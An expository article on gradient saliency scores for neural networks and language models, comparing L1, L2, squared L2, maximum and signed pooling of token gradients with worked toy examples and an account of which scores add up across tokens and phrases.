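# Gradient norms as saliency scores: L1, squared L2 and additivity

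## Gradients, tokens and neurons

A saliency score is a number that estimates how much one part of a neural network's input, or one neuron inside the network, matters to the output. Gradient saliency is one of the oldest scoring methods and one of those that need the least computation. It differentiates the output with respect to that input or neuron and takes the size of the result as the score. Ecologists ranked the inputs of small networks this way in the early 2000s. Researchers now use the method on language models, for instance to find the words in a prompt that most influence an answer.

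### A function and its rate of change

After training, a network's weights are fixed, and the network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of neurons. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes each neuron as taking the activations of the previous layer and performing a simple computation on them, such as a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's own activation.

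Here $x$ is the network's input and $f(x)$ is one number chosen from its output. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which $f$ changes when $x_i$ alone moves slightly from its current value. The gradient is the vector of all these derivatives, and it generally differs from one input to another.

A toy network makes this concrete. Its input consists of two tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and each token enters as a pair of numbers: $a=(2,1)$ and $b=(1,2)$. There are two hidden neurons and one output:

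$$h_1=\max(0,\;2a_1-a_2+b_1+b_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;a_1+2a_2+b_1),\qquad f=2h_1-h_2.$$

At this input, $h_1=6$, $h_2=5$ and $f=7$. Raising $a_1$ from 2 to 2.1 increases $f$ by 0.3 to 7.3, so the derivative with respect to $a_1$ is $0.3/0.1=3$. Raising $a_2$ by 0.1 instead lowers $f$ to 6.6, so the derivative with respect to $a_2$ is −4. The gradient with respect to $(a_1,a_2,b_1,b_2)$ is $(3,-4,1,2)$.

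These rates hold only for small changes. If $a_2$ increases by 10, a rate of −4 predicts that $f$ will fall by 40, but $f$ falls by only 32 because $h_1$ reaches zero partway through and stays there.

### One forward pass, one backward pass

Nudging each input number in turn takes one run of the network per number, and real inputs contain many numbers. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) uses a classifier that takes documents of up to 400 tokens with 300 numbers per token, so a single document can have up to 120,000 derivatives. Backpropagation computes all of them in one forward and one backward pass.

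The forward pass computes and stores the activations. The backward pass starts from the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer. In the toy network $f=2h_1-h_2$, so the derivative for $h_1$ is 2 and the derivative for $h_2$ is −1. Both neurons are above zero, where $\max(0,\cdot)$ has slope 1 (below zero the slope is 0, so no gradient would pass back through the neuron). The number $a_1$ feeds $h_1$ with weight 2 and $h_2$ with weight 1, so its derivative is $2\cdot 2+(-1)\cdot 1=3$, the same value the nudge gave.

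For a network with $n$ layers this amounts to a long matrix product, which Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek (1995), in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, wrote as

$$D_nW_n\,D_{n-1}W_{n-1}\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where each $W$ holds a layer's weights and each $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of that layer's activation functions. With a single output, the backward pass multiplies from the left, so it only ever has to carry one vector. Training relies on the same algorithm, but there the derivatives are those of the loss with respect to the weights. Saliency leaves the weights alone and differentiates with respect to inputs or activations.

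### Which output to differentiate

A classifier ends in one raw score per class, and a language model in one raw score for every token that could come next. These raw scores are logits. The softmax function turns the logits $S_k$ into probabilities $p_k=e^{S_k}/\sum_j e^{S_j}$, and training usually minimises the loss $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. Logit, probability, log-probability and loss are all single numbers, and one can find work that differentiates each of them. Their gradients stand in a simple relation:

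$$\nabla\log p_c=\nabla S_c-\sum_k p_k\nabla S_k,\qquad \nabla p_c=p_c\,\nabla\log p_c.$$

Using the loss on class $c$ only flips the sign of the first expression. For any one input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the loss on the same class therefore differ only by a scalar factor, so gradient size ranks the tokens identically under all three. The logit can give a different ranking. Suppose a small change to some token raises every logit by the same amount. The softmax cancels a common shift, so the change has no effect on $f$ when $f$ is a probability, but it may have a large effect when $f$ is a logit.

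The overall factor also matters, but only when comparing inputs. With two classes and $p_c=0.99$, the gradient of the probability is about a hundredth of the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Every token's gradient shrinks by the same proportion, so the order within the text stays the same, but it is risky to compare its scores with those from a text with a less confident prediction.

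There is no settled convention for whether to take gradients of logits or probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which made gradient maps popular for images. They gave their reason when discussing a related technique, synthesising an image that maximises a class, where an optimiser can raise the class's probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, and suggests log-probabilities as a third option.

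*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a version of the relation above for Grad-CAM, a method that turns gradients inside an image network into a coarse heatmap. The heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the target class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. The subtraction can remove regions that belong to a different class, which seems a fair reason to use probabilities when explaining why the model chose one class over another.

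For language models, there are a few other choices of quantity to differentiate. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing models by their attributions, uses the total log-probability of all the tokens in an answer option. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the log-odds of the answer HIGH against the answer LOW. Each quantity is a single number, so the same two passes are enough to compute its gradient.

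### Why tokens need pooling

A word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual remedy. Because text is symbolic and networks work on continuous inputs, a table maps each token in the vocabulary to a vector, called its embedding. The rest of the network receives the embedding, so one can differentiate with respect to the embedding but not the token itself.

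The backward pass returns one derivative per embedding dimension, so a single token may have hundreds or thousands of them. A unit is whatever receives a score (a token, a phrase, a neuron, or one embedding coordinate), and its block is the set of coordinates that belong to it. In the toy network, the first token's block of derivatives is $(3,-4)$ and the second token's is $(1,2)$. Comparing how much the two tokens matter requires one number for each, and pooling is the reduction of a block to that number.

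*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists two ways to reduce a token's block of derivatives to a single score. One takes a norm of the block. The other multiplies each derivative by the value of its coordinate, adds up the products and takes the absolute value, which gives the unsigned form of gradient × input. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which looks for hidden triggers in language models, arranges the derivatives as a matrix with one row per token and takes the L2 norm of each row.

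A neuron is simpler than a token because its activation at one position in the text is a single number, and so is the derivative with respect to it (2 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$). Nothing needs pooling at that position, but a neuron in a language model has an activation at every token position, so a score for a whole text has to combine them. Some internal quantities are blocks of numbers, as embeddings are. The clinical study just mentioned, for example, differentiates with respect to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result.

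### From small networks to text

The squared derivative was first used in this literature to score whole networks, not individual inputs. Dimopoulos and colleagues wanted to pick, from many networks trained on the same data, the one that would do best on new data. They reasoned that a network that has fitted the noise reacts too strongly to small changes in its input. They examined several indices, including the squared norm of the gradient, summed over the training examples. For each of four small curve-fitting problems, they trained 50 networks from random starting weights and correlated this index with the error on held-out data. The correlations were 0.09, 0.87, 0.39 and 0.69, so the index was useful on some problems and nearly worthless on one. Their own index, which also used second derivatives, did better on all four, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.96.

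That step appears in Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, published in 2003. They compared seven ways of measuring what each input contributes, on a network that predicted the density of brown trout spawning sites from features of the habitat, and judged the method of partial derivatives the most useful. For each input variable $i$ the method adds up the squared derivatives over the $N$ observations:

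$$SSD_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x^{(j)}}\right)^2.$$

The method is still used. Hadjisolomou, Stefanidis and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Contribution of the Environmental Parameters to Eutrophication*, applied it to a seven-input network that predicted algal growth in a Greek lake, and reported that water temperature had 50% of the relative importance and dissolved phosphorus 17%. *Prediction of Xe/Kr Separation in Metal-Organic Frameworks by a Precursor-Based Neural Network* gives the formula for such percentages, which divides each $SSD_i$ by the total over all inputs. Using this formula assumes that the total is meaningful.

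A gradient-based saliency score also depends on the units of the inputs. If a length is recorded in metres instead of centimetres, the derivative with respect to it becomes 100 times larger and the squared derivative 10,000 times larger, although the model's predictions stay the same. *NeuralSens* (2020), which describes software for the method, therefore tells users to normalise their inputs first.

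Simonyan and colleagues justified using the gradient by analogy with linear models. If a class score is $w^{T}I+b$ for an image $I$, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A colour pixel has three derivatives to combine into one score, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. They then used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition challenge, with a network trained without object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for the team's own entry the year before, both of which were trained on locations.

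Within months, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) applied the backward pass to text, using film reviews, in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They differentiated the loss against the opposite of the network's own prediction. This helps when there are two classes, because a confident model's loss has almost no gradient against the predicted class but keeps nearly all of its gradient against the other. A separate, simpler classifier was right 82.8% of the time when given only the highest-scoring fifth of each review's sentences, compared with 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on a random fifth.

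Denil and colleagues score a word by differentiating with respect to the token's entry in the vocabulary. By the chain rule, this derivative is the dot product of the gradient block with the embedding, and its absolute value is the score. The method is therefore unsigned gradient × input. Later papers, including one by Arras and colleagues, cite it as an example of scoring by gradient magnitude, which is not quite accurate for words. In the toy network, the first token scores $|2\cdot 3+1\cdot(-4)|=2$ and the second scores $|1\cdot 1+2\cdot 2|=5$, so the second ranks higher even though the first has a much larger gradient.

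Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used plain absolute derivatives and at first did not pool them. Their heatmaps for sentiment classifiers show one row per word and one cell per embedding dimension. For "I hate the movie", the derivatives were concentrated on "hate" in all three recurrent networks they tested. For the longer sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of the three networks had large derivatives only in the second clause. Yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone. The first clause must therefore have determined the classification, despite its small derivatives. Li and colleagues attributed this to the derivative being only a rough approximation in a highly nonlinear model.

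*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes gradient × input as a simple replacement for plain gradients that performs better. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models, found that averaging gradients along a path of inputs was more reliable than using plain gradients. The 2013 plain-gradient method is still in use, and *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) includes it among its attribution methods.

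Arras and colleagues brought the squared derivative from the ecological work into text classification. They score each of a word's 300 dimensions by its squared derivative, then sum these scores to get the word's score. Summing over the words gives the document's score, which equals the squared norm of the whole gradient. This raises the questions of whether the scores of separate units always add up to the group's score, for which pooling methods they do, and what the total measures. In the toy network, the four squared derivatives are 9, 16, 1 and 4, which add up to 30 rather than to the output of 7.

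## Turning a token's gradient into one score

A hypothetical model has four embedding dimensions and two input tokens, A with gradient $(3,0,0,0)$ and B with gradient $(1,-1,1,-1)$. Near this input, the output depends on only one of A's coordinates but on all four of B's, each of which has a weaker effect. The pooling rule determines which token gets the higher score.

Let $g=(g_1,\dots,g_d)$ be a token's block of derivatives, where $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions. The usual rules give A and B these scores:

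| Rule | Formula | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | $\sum_i \lvert g_i\rvert$ | 3 | 4 |
| Mean absolute value | $\frac1d\sum_i \lvert g_i\rvert$ | 0.75 | 1 |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$ | 3 | 2 |
| Squared L2 norm | $\sum_i g_i^2$ | 9 | 4 |
| Maximum absolute value | $\max_i \lvert g_i\rvert$ | 3 | 1 |
| Signed sum | $\sum_i g_i$ | 3 | 0 |
| Signed mean | $\frac1d\sum_i g_i$ | 0.75 | 0 |

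L1 ranks token B above token A, but squared L2 ranks A higher, with a score more than twice B's. The signed sum gives B a score of zero, although changing any one of B's coordinates alone would change the output.

The two means divide by $d$, which is the same for every token in a model, so they rank tokens as the corresponding sums do. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) credits Li and colleagues with both the mean absolute value and the L1 norm, and lists other groups that use the L2 norm or the signed mean. It compares L1, L2 and the signed mean, each for logits and for probabilities, which makes six versions of the gradient saliency score.

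The name a paper gives a score does not reliably identify its formula. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020) lists an "L2 norm" whose formula is the sum of squares with no root, which is the squared L2 norm. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) includes the root, but applies the formula to whatever per-dimension scores a method produces. For gradient × input, those scores are products of derivative and embedding value, so their L2 norm is a different quantity from the L2 norm of the gradient.

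### Signed and unsigned rules

The signed sum is the rate at which the output changes when all of a token's coordinates increase by the same amount. For B, the two positive and two negative entries cancel. This direction seems arbitrary, because an embedding coordinate's sign has no inherent meaning. If we flipped the sign of the second coordinate for every token in the vocabulary, and flipped the sign of the weights that multiply it, the model would compute the same function. B's gradient would become $(1,1,1,-1)$ and its signed sum would go from 0 to 2, but none of the unsigned scores would change.

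Gradient × input doesn't have this problem, since the flip changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged. It can also give a token the opposite sign from the signed sum. If the first coordinate of A's embedding is −1, gradient × input gives A a score of −3 and the signed sum gives +3. Sushil and colleagues found that the two rules often gave the same word opposite signs in recurrent networks that classified clinical notes. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show a similar case for a sentiment model. The signed mean, L1, L2 and gradient × input all gave the word "questionable" a large score, but of these four only gradient × input marked its contribution as negative.

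An unsigned norm cannot give a token the wrong sign, but it also doesn't show which way the token pushes the prediction. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, which displays such scores, gives an example. Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" in "a sometimes tedious film" changes the model's prediction from negative to positive. The signed scores change substantially, but the L2 scores hardly change. This is a defect only if the user wants to know the direction of a token's effect. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses the L2 norm to measure how strongly each input token affects the hidden embeddings in BERT, a language model, where only the absolute size matters. It calls gradient × input the natural choice when the sign matters.

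Signs also complicate comparisons between rules. In one example sentence from Bastings and colleagues, the token "eastwood" gets the highest score under the L2 norm and the lowest under gradient × input. These results can be consistent, because the lowest score on a signed scale may be strongly negative, which would make the token influential under both rules.

### What each norm measures

The norms look like arbitrary ways of summarising a list of numbers. Each of them, however, answers a definite question about small changes to the embedding. If $\delta$ is such a change, the output changes by approximately

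$$g\cdot\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

How large this can get depends on which changes count as small.

Suppose first that each coordinate can move by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The output increases most when every coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign. This increase is $\varepsilon\sum_i\lvert g_i\rvert$, or $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, changing A can raise the output by 0.3, and changing B can raise it by 0.4.

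Now suppose the limit applies to the Euclidean length of $\delta$, so that $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g\cdot\delta$ is at most the L2 norm of $g$ times the length of $\delta$. The largest increase is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm, reached when $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and points along $g$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best change for A moves only the first coordinate, by 0.1, and raises the output by 0.3. The best change for B moves each of the four coordinates by 0.05 and raises the output by 0.2. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to justify L2 scores for tokens in large language models.

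A third possibility is to cap the total movement, $\sum_i\lvert\delta_i\rvert\le\varepsilon$. Changing only the most sensitive coordinate then has the largest first-order effect, so the score is the gradient's maximum absolute value, 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule. If the $p$-norm of the change is at most $\varepsilon$, the largest first-order effect is $\varepsilon$ times the $q$-norm of the gradient, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The paper is about adversarial images, which differ from ordinary ones by tiny changes chosen to fool a classifier, and it uses the gradient of the loss.

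These budgets explain why the order of A and B reverses. The cap on each coordinate lets all four of B's coordinates move by 0.1, which moves the embedding a distance of 0.2. The Euclidean budget limits that distance to 0.1. A's best change has length 0.1 under both budgets, because moving its other three coordinates has no effect.

The L2 norm is also useful for bounding changes in a model's output. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) study why language models respond differently to prompts with the same meaning. To first order, the difference in the next token's log-probability is at most the L2 norm of the gradient times the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient norm falls from the early layers to the late ones, but the distance grows from almost zero to about 70, and the bound grows with it. Liu and Chu conclude that such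 models can't easily keep the log-probability difference near zero.

However, the difference can be small even when the bound is large. For example, moving A's second coordinate by 1 gives a bound of 3 but a first-order effect of exactly 0. Liu and Chu also drop the higher-order terms because, they argue, the two prompts lie close together. This is doubtful at a distance of 70, though how doubtful depends on the scale of the hidden states. They did test the role of distance by forcing the two hidden states to coincide at a chosen layer, and prompt sensitivity fell. That supports the claim that distance matters, but under almost any theory we would expect making the states equal to help.

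### Squared L2 as a gradient step and as noise

The squared L2 norm needs a different account, because it doubles the gradient's role. Take a gradient step, $\delta=\eta g$, where $\eta$ is a fixed step size. The first-order gain is

$$g\cdot(\eta g)=\eta\sum_i g_i^2 .$$

With $\eta=0.1$, A's embedding moves by 0.3 and the output increases by 0.9. B's embedding moves by 0.2 and the output increases by 0.4. The two embeddings no longer move the same distance, so A's gain is larger both because its slope is steeper and because its embedding moves further.

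The L2 norm also measures how strongly the output responds to noise, which doesn't require choosing a direction. If we add independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate, the first-order change in the output has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2$, because the cross terms between coordinates average to zero. The squared L2 norm is therefore proportional to the variance of this change, and the L2 norm is proportional to its standard deviation. For $\sigma=0.1$, the variances are 0.09 for A and 0.04 for B, and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.2.

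Random noise has a much weaker effect than a well-chosen change of the same size. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates typically has length $\sigma\sqrt d$. A change of that length along the gradient would have an effect $\sqrt d$ times the standard deviation of the noise's effect, which is a factor of 2 in four dimensions and 64 in 4,096. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that the coordinates' contributions add up under adversarial noise but statistically cancel under random noise.

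Liu and colleagues extend the random-change argument from one output number to the whole distribution over next tokens. They measure the shift in that distribution by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Because it has its minimum at the unchanged input, its first-order term vanishes and the leading term is quadratic. Averaged over random directions of fixed length $\varepsilon$, the shift that a token can cause is approximately

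$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2d}\sum_k \lambda_k\,\lVert g_k\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the model's final hidden state along its $k$-th direction, taken with respect to the token's embedding, and $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the distribution responds to changes in that direction. The expression is therefore a weighted sum of squared L2 norms. Each term requires its own backward pass, and Liu and colleagues keep only the term with the largest weight. In Llama 3.2 1B, that weight makes up about 37% of the total weight on average, and the ten largest make up about 65%.

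In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measure a whole network's robustness to input changes by the norm of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. They found that this norm correlated well with how networks perform on new data, roughly the relation that Dimopoulos and colleagues were looking for in 1995 with much smaller networks.

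A similar argument covers pooling over observations, as in the ecologists' sums of squared derivatives. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, criticize earlier work for not justifying its pooling rules. They nudge one input variable by a different small amount in each observation, and define sensitivity as the largest total change in the outputs for a given limit on the nudges. If the total change is the sum of absolute changes, limiting the size of each nudge separately gives the L1 norm of the derivatives over the observations, and limiting the Euclidean norm of all the nudges together gives the L2 norm. If the same norm measures both the nudges and the changes in output, sensitivity depends only on the largest absolute derivative.

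### Concentrated and spread-out gradients

For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is smallest when one coordinate holds the whole gradient and largest when all coordinates have derivatives of equal size:

$$\lVert g\rVert_2\;\le\;\lVert g\rVert_1\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\lVert g\rVert_2 .$$

A is at the lower limit, with both norms equal to 3, and B is at the upper limit, with an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2. These limits mean that L1 can reverse an L2 ranking only if the two L2 norms are within a factor of $\sqrt d$ (2 in four dimensions) of each other. If A's one nonzero derivative were 5, A would score higher than B under both rules.

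In a model with 4,096 dimensions the factor is 64, so the inequality rules out very little. Reversals may still be uncommon, because they require two gradients that are similar in size but different in shape. If the entries of every token's gradient resemble draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the L1 norm is close to $0.8\sqrt d$ times the L2 norm for all tokens, and in 4,096 dimensions the ratio varies by well under one percent. The two rules then give nearly the same order. The orders differ more when some tokens' gradients are concentrated in a few coordinates and others are spread across many.

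However, whether a gradient is concentrated depends on the choice of axes. We can store every embedding in rotated coordinates and rotate it back before the rest of the network receives it, without changing any output. One such rotation turns B's gradient into $(2,0,0,0)$ and A's into $(1.5,1.5,1.5,1.5)$. The L1 score then rises from 3 to 6 for A and falls from 4 to 2 for B, which reverses their ranking even though the model's outputs are the same. The L2 norms are still 3 for A and 2 for B.

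This is a fairly serious argument for L2 when individual coordinates have no meaning. It is weaker for the ecological networks, where the coordinates are quantities such as water temperature and dissolved phosphorus, and there is no reason to rotate one into another. Limiting each variable's movement separately makes sense there, and could also make sense for a language model if training had given particular embedding coordinates a special role.

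### The number of dimensions

Gradients with more coordinates have larger L1 and L2 norms, other things being equal. If a gradient has $d$ coordinates of typical size $m$, its L1 norm is about $dm$, its L2 norm about $\sqrt d\,m$ and its squared L2 norm about $dm^2$. Extending B's pattern of ones and minus ones from 4 to 16 coordinates raises its L1 norm from 4 to 16, its L2 norm from 2 to 4 and its squared L2 norm from 4 to 16, but leaves the maximum at 1. This doesn't affect the ranking of tokens within one model, but it affects comparisons between models and any fixed threshold for a "high" score.

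Dividing the L1 norm by $d$, which gives the mean absolute value, usually overcorrects for dimension. Standard initialisation gives a neuron's weights a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so a typical derivative shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. The L1 norm then grows only like $\sqrt d$, and the L2 norm stays level. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions would double the L1 norm and halve the mean absolute value.

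Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the gradient's L1 norm grows as $\sqrt d$ for a wide class of untrained image networks. They also observed this growth after training, though strong regularisation weakened it. In their work $d$ is the number of pixels in an image, so applying the result to the embedding dimensions of one token is a reasonable analogy, but still an analogy.

### Why L2 and squared L2 rank single tokens alike

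Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so if one token's gradient has a larger L2 norm than another's, it also has a larger squared L2 norm. A list of the ten highest-scoring tokens in a text is therefore the same under both scores.

Researchers use this freedom both to square the norm and to remove the square. *OrthoRank* (2025), which selects tokens to make language models run faster, uses the gradient of the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state $h$ and that of the text's first token. The squared norm of this gradient simplifies to $(1-\cos^2)/\lVert h\rVert^2$. Since the hidden states after the first have nearly equal length, the tokens with the largest gradients are those whose hidden states are most nearly at right angles to the first token's. Liu and colleagues derive a squared norm, then drop its constant weight and report the plain L2 norm.

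Squaring does change the sizes of the gaps between scores. A's score is 1.5 times B's under L2 and 2.25 times B's under squared L2. If the two scores have to sum to one, A gets 60% under L2 and 69% under squared L2. This difference matters whenever the scores are used in a further calculation, including any sum over several tokens.

*Unmasking Backdoors*, for example, divides each token's L2 norm by the average for the text and multiplies the result by a score based on attention. Suppose A and B have L2 norms of 3 and 2 and attention scores of 0.5 and 0.8. The division scales both tokens equally, so we can leave it out when comparing them. The products are then 1.5 and 1.6, so B looks more suspicious. With squared norms they would be 4.5 and 3.2, so A would look more suspicious.

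*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) takes the gradient norm of the next token's log-probability at each input position, scales the scores for each output position to sum to one, and averages them over a sample of output positions. Because of this scaling, squaring the norms first could change the final order of the input positions. The paper uses these scores as a proxy that takes less compute than the Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm of a whole matrix, here the derivatives of all the logits with respect to one token's embedding.

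### The rules in use

Recent work on language models uses both the L1 and L2 norms. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) pools each token's gradient with L1, including in a contrastive version that takes the gradient of the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens, such as "has" and "have". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) computes the contrastive score with both L1 and L2. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes the L1 norm as a baseline for its own method. *GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) uses L1 and gradient × input in multi-agent language-model systems to find which agent's output most influenced a later output.

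Software can hide the choice between the L1 norm and the signed sum. The gradient explainer in ferret, a library for explaining text models, computes gradient × input by default and sums over the embedding dimensions. If the user turns off the multiplication, it calls the Saliency function from another library, Captum, and sums the result in the same way. That sum is the L1 norm if Saliency returns absolute derivatives and the signed sum if it returns raw ones, so token B could score 4 or 0 depending on a Captum setting.

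| Work or software | Year | Pooling rule | Quantity differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues | 2013 | Maximum absolute value, over a pixel's three colours | Class logit |
| Arras and colleagues | 2016 | Squared L2 | Class score |
| *On Identifiability in Transformers* | 2019 | L2 | Hidden embeddings |
| Sushil and colleagues | 2020 | Squared L2, signed sum and gradient × input | Predicted class output |
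| *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* | 2023 | L1 | Next-token score, or the difference between two |
| *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* | 2024 | L1 and L2 | Difference between two next-token outputs |
| *Learning to Attribute with Attention* | 2025 | L1 | Log-probability of the generated text |
| *Unmasking Backdoors* | 2025 | L2 | Logit of the predicted class |
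| *OrthoRank* | 2025 | Squared L2 | Cosine similarity of two hidden states |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | L1 and gradient × input | Probability of a later agent's output |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | L2 | A logit, or another projection of the final hidden state |
| Liu and Chu | 2026 | L2 | Log-probability of the next token |
| *ABLE* | 2026 | Gradient × input | Log-probability of an answer option |
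| *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* | 2026 | Frobenius norm | All next-token logits |
| Learning Interpretability Tool | Software | L2 and gradient × input | Class prediction |
| ferret | Software | Gradient × input by default | Class logit |

Some of these methods pool a second time, across tokens, because they score units larger than a token. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* scores a source by summing the L1 norms of its tokens' gradients, while Yang and colleagues score an agent's output by the mean or maximum of its token scores.

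## Why L1 and squared L2 scores add up across units

Suppose tokens A and B, with gradients $(3,0,0,0)$ and $(1,-1,1,-1)$, form a two-word phrase. The phrase is also a unit, with a block of eight derivatives, $(3,0,0,0,1,-1,1,-1)$. Its L1 norm is 7, the sum of the tokens' L1 norms of 3 and 4. Its squared L2 norm is 13, the sum of 9 and 4. But its L2 norm is $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.61$, while the tokens' L2 norms add up to 5.

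### The proof and its conditions

Choose any power $p>0$ and score a block $U$ by

$$S_p(U)=\sum_{i\in U}\lvert g_i\rvert^p .$$

If two blocks $U$ and $V$ have no coordinate in common, every coordinate of the combined block belongs to exactly one of them, so the sum splits in two:

$$S_p(U\cup V)=\sum_{i\in U}\lvert g_i\rvert^p+\sum_{i\in V}\lvert g_i\rvert^p=S_p(U)+S_p(V).$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the L1 norm and $p=2$ the squared L2 norm. The same step works for any number of blocks and at every level, so coordinate scores add up to token scores, token scores to phrase scores, and phrase scores to the score of the whole text. The proof assumes only that the network's derivatives exist.

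Additivity assumes that the blocks don't overlap. In "not very good", the phrases "not very" and "very good" share a word, so adding their scores counts that word twice. All the derivatives must also come from the same gradient, taken for one output at one input. The group's score must use the same formula as its members' scores, including any constants. The mean absolute value can break this last condition. It is 0.75 for A and 1 for B, but averaging over the phrase's eight coordinates gives 0.875. Dividing by 4 for every unit, whatever its size, gives 1.75 for the phrase and restores additivity.

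The score stays additive if we replace $\lvert g_i\rvert^p$ with any other function of a single derivative. The signed sum and gradient × input are also additive, because each coordinate contributes its own term. Every additive score is a sum of single-coordinate scores, since we can split any block into its coordinates. A score is therefore not additive if a coordinate's contribution depends on the other coordinates in the block. For example, with the L2 norm, a derivative of 1 adds 1 to the score of an otherwise zero block, but only about 0.16 to a block whose norm is already 3.

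The maximum isn't additive either. It is 3 for the phrase, but the tokens' maxima are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. With both the L2 norm and the maximum, the separate scores can add up to more than the group's score but never less. For $n$ tokens with equal L2 norms, the sum is $\sqrt n$ times the norm of the combined block, or 20 times for a text of 400 tokens.

L2 norms and maxima can still be used for groups of tokens, but adding them directly is a mistake. A phrase's L2 norm is the square root of the sum of its tokens' squared L2 norms, and its maximum is the largest of its tokens' maxima.

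Arras and colleagues chose the squared norm in 2016 because it is additive, so a document's total can be written as a sum over the input variables. They note that earlier work scored groups of input variables in other ways, such as by the largest absolute derivative. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) defines the score of any group of dimensions as the sum of its members' scores.

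*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman et al., 2019) lists both the absolute and the squared derivative as scores for a single coordinate, and uses the squared one. It also lists what the scores from different methods add up to. For gradient × input, the total is the dot product of the whole gradient with the whole input. The paper gives no such total for occlusion, which scores a word by setting its embedding to zero and measuring the change in the output.

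*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the L1 and squared L2 norms as both "on an additive scale", so that the scores of neurons, tokens or words sum to the score of a larger portion of the input. The proof above supports this for units whose derivatives are separate entries of one gradient, so it does not cover neurons in different layers.

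### Phrases

As an example, one token has a gradient with an L2 norm of 3, while a phrase has two tokens whose gradients each have an L2 norm of 2.

| Score | One token of norm 3 | Two tokens of norm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the tokens' L2 norms | 3 | 4 |
| L2 norm of the combined block | 3 | 2.83 |
| Sum of the tokens' squared L2 norms | 9 | 8 |
| Squared L2 norm of the combined block | 9 | 8 |

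The phrase ranks above the single token if we sum its tokens' L2 norms, but below it if we take the L2 norm of the whole phrase. With squared L2 norms, the phrase gets the same score whether we pool token by token or all at once.

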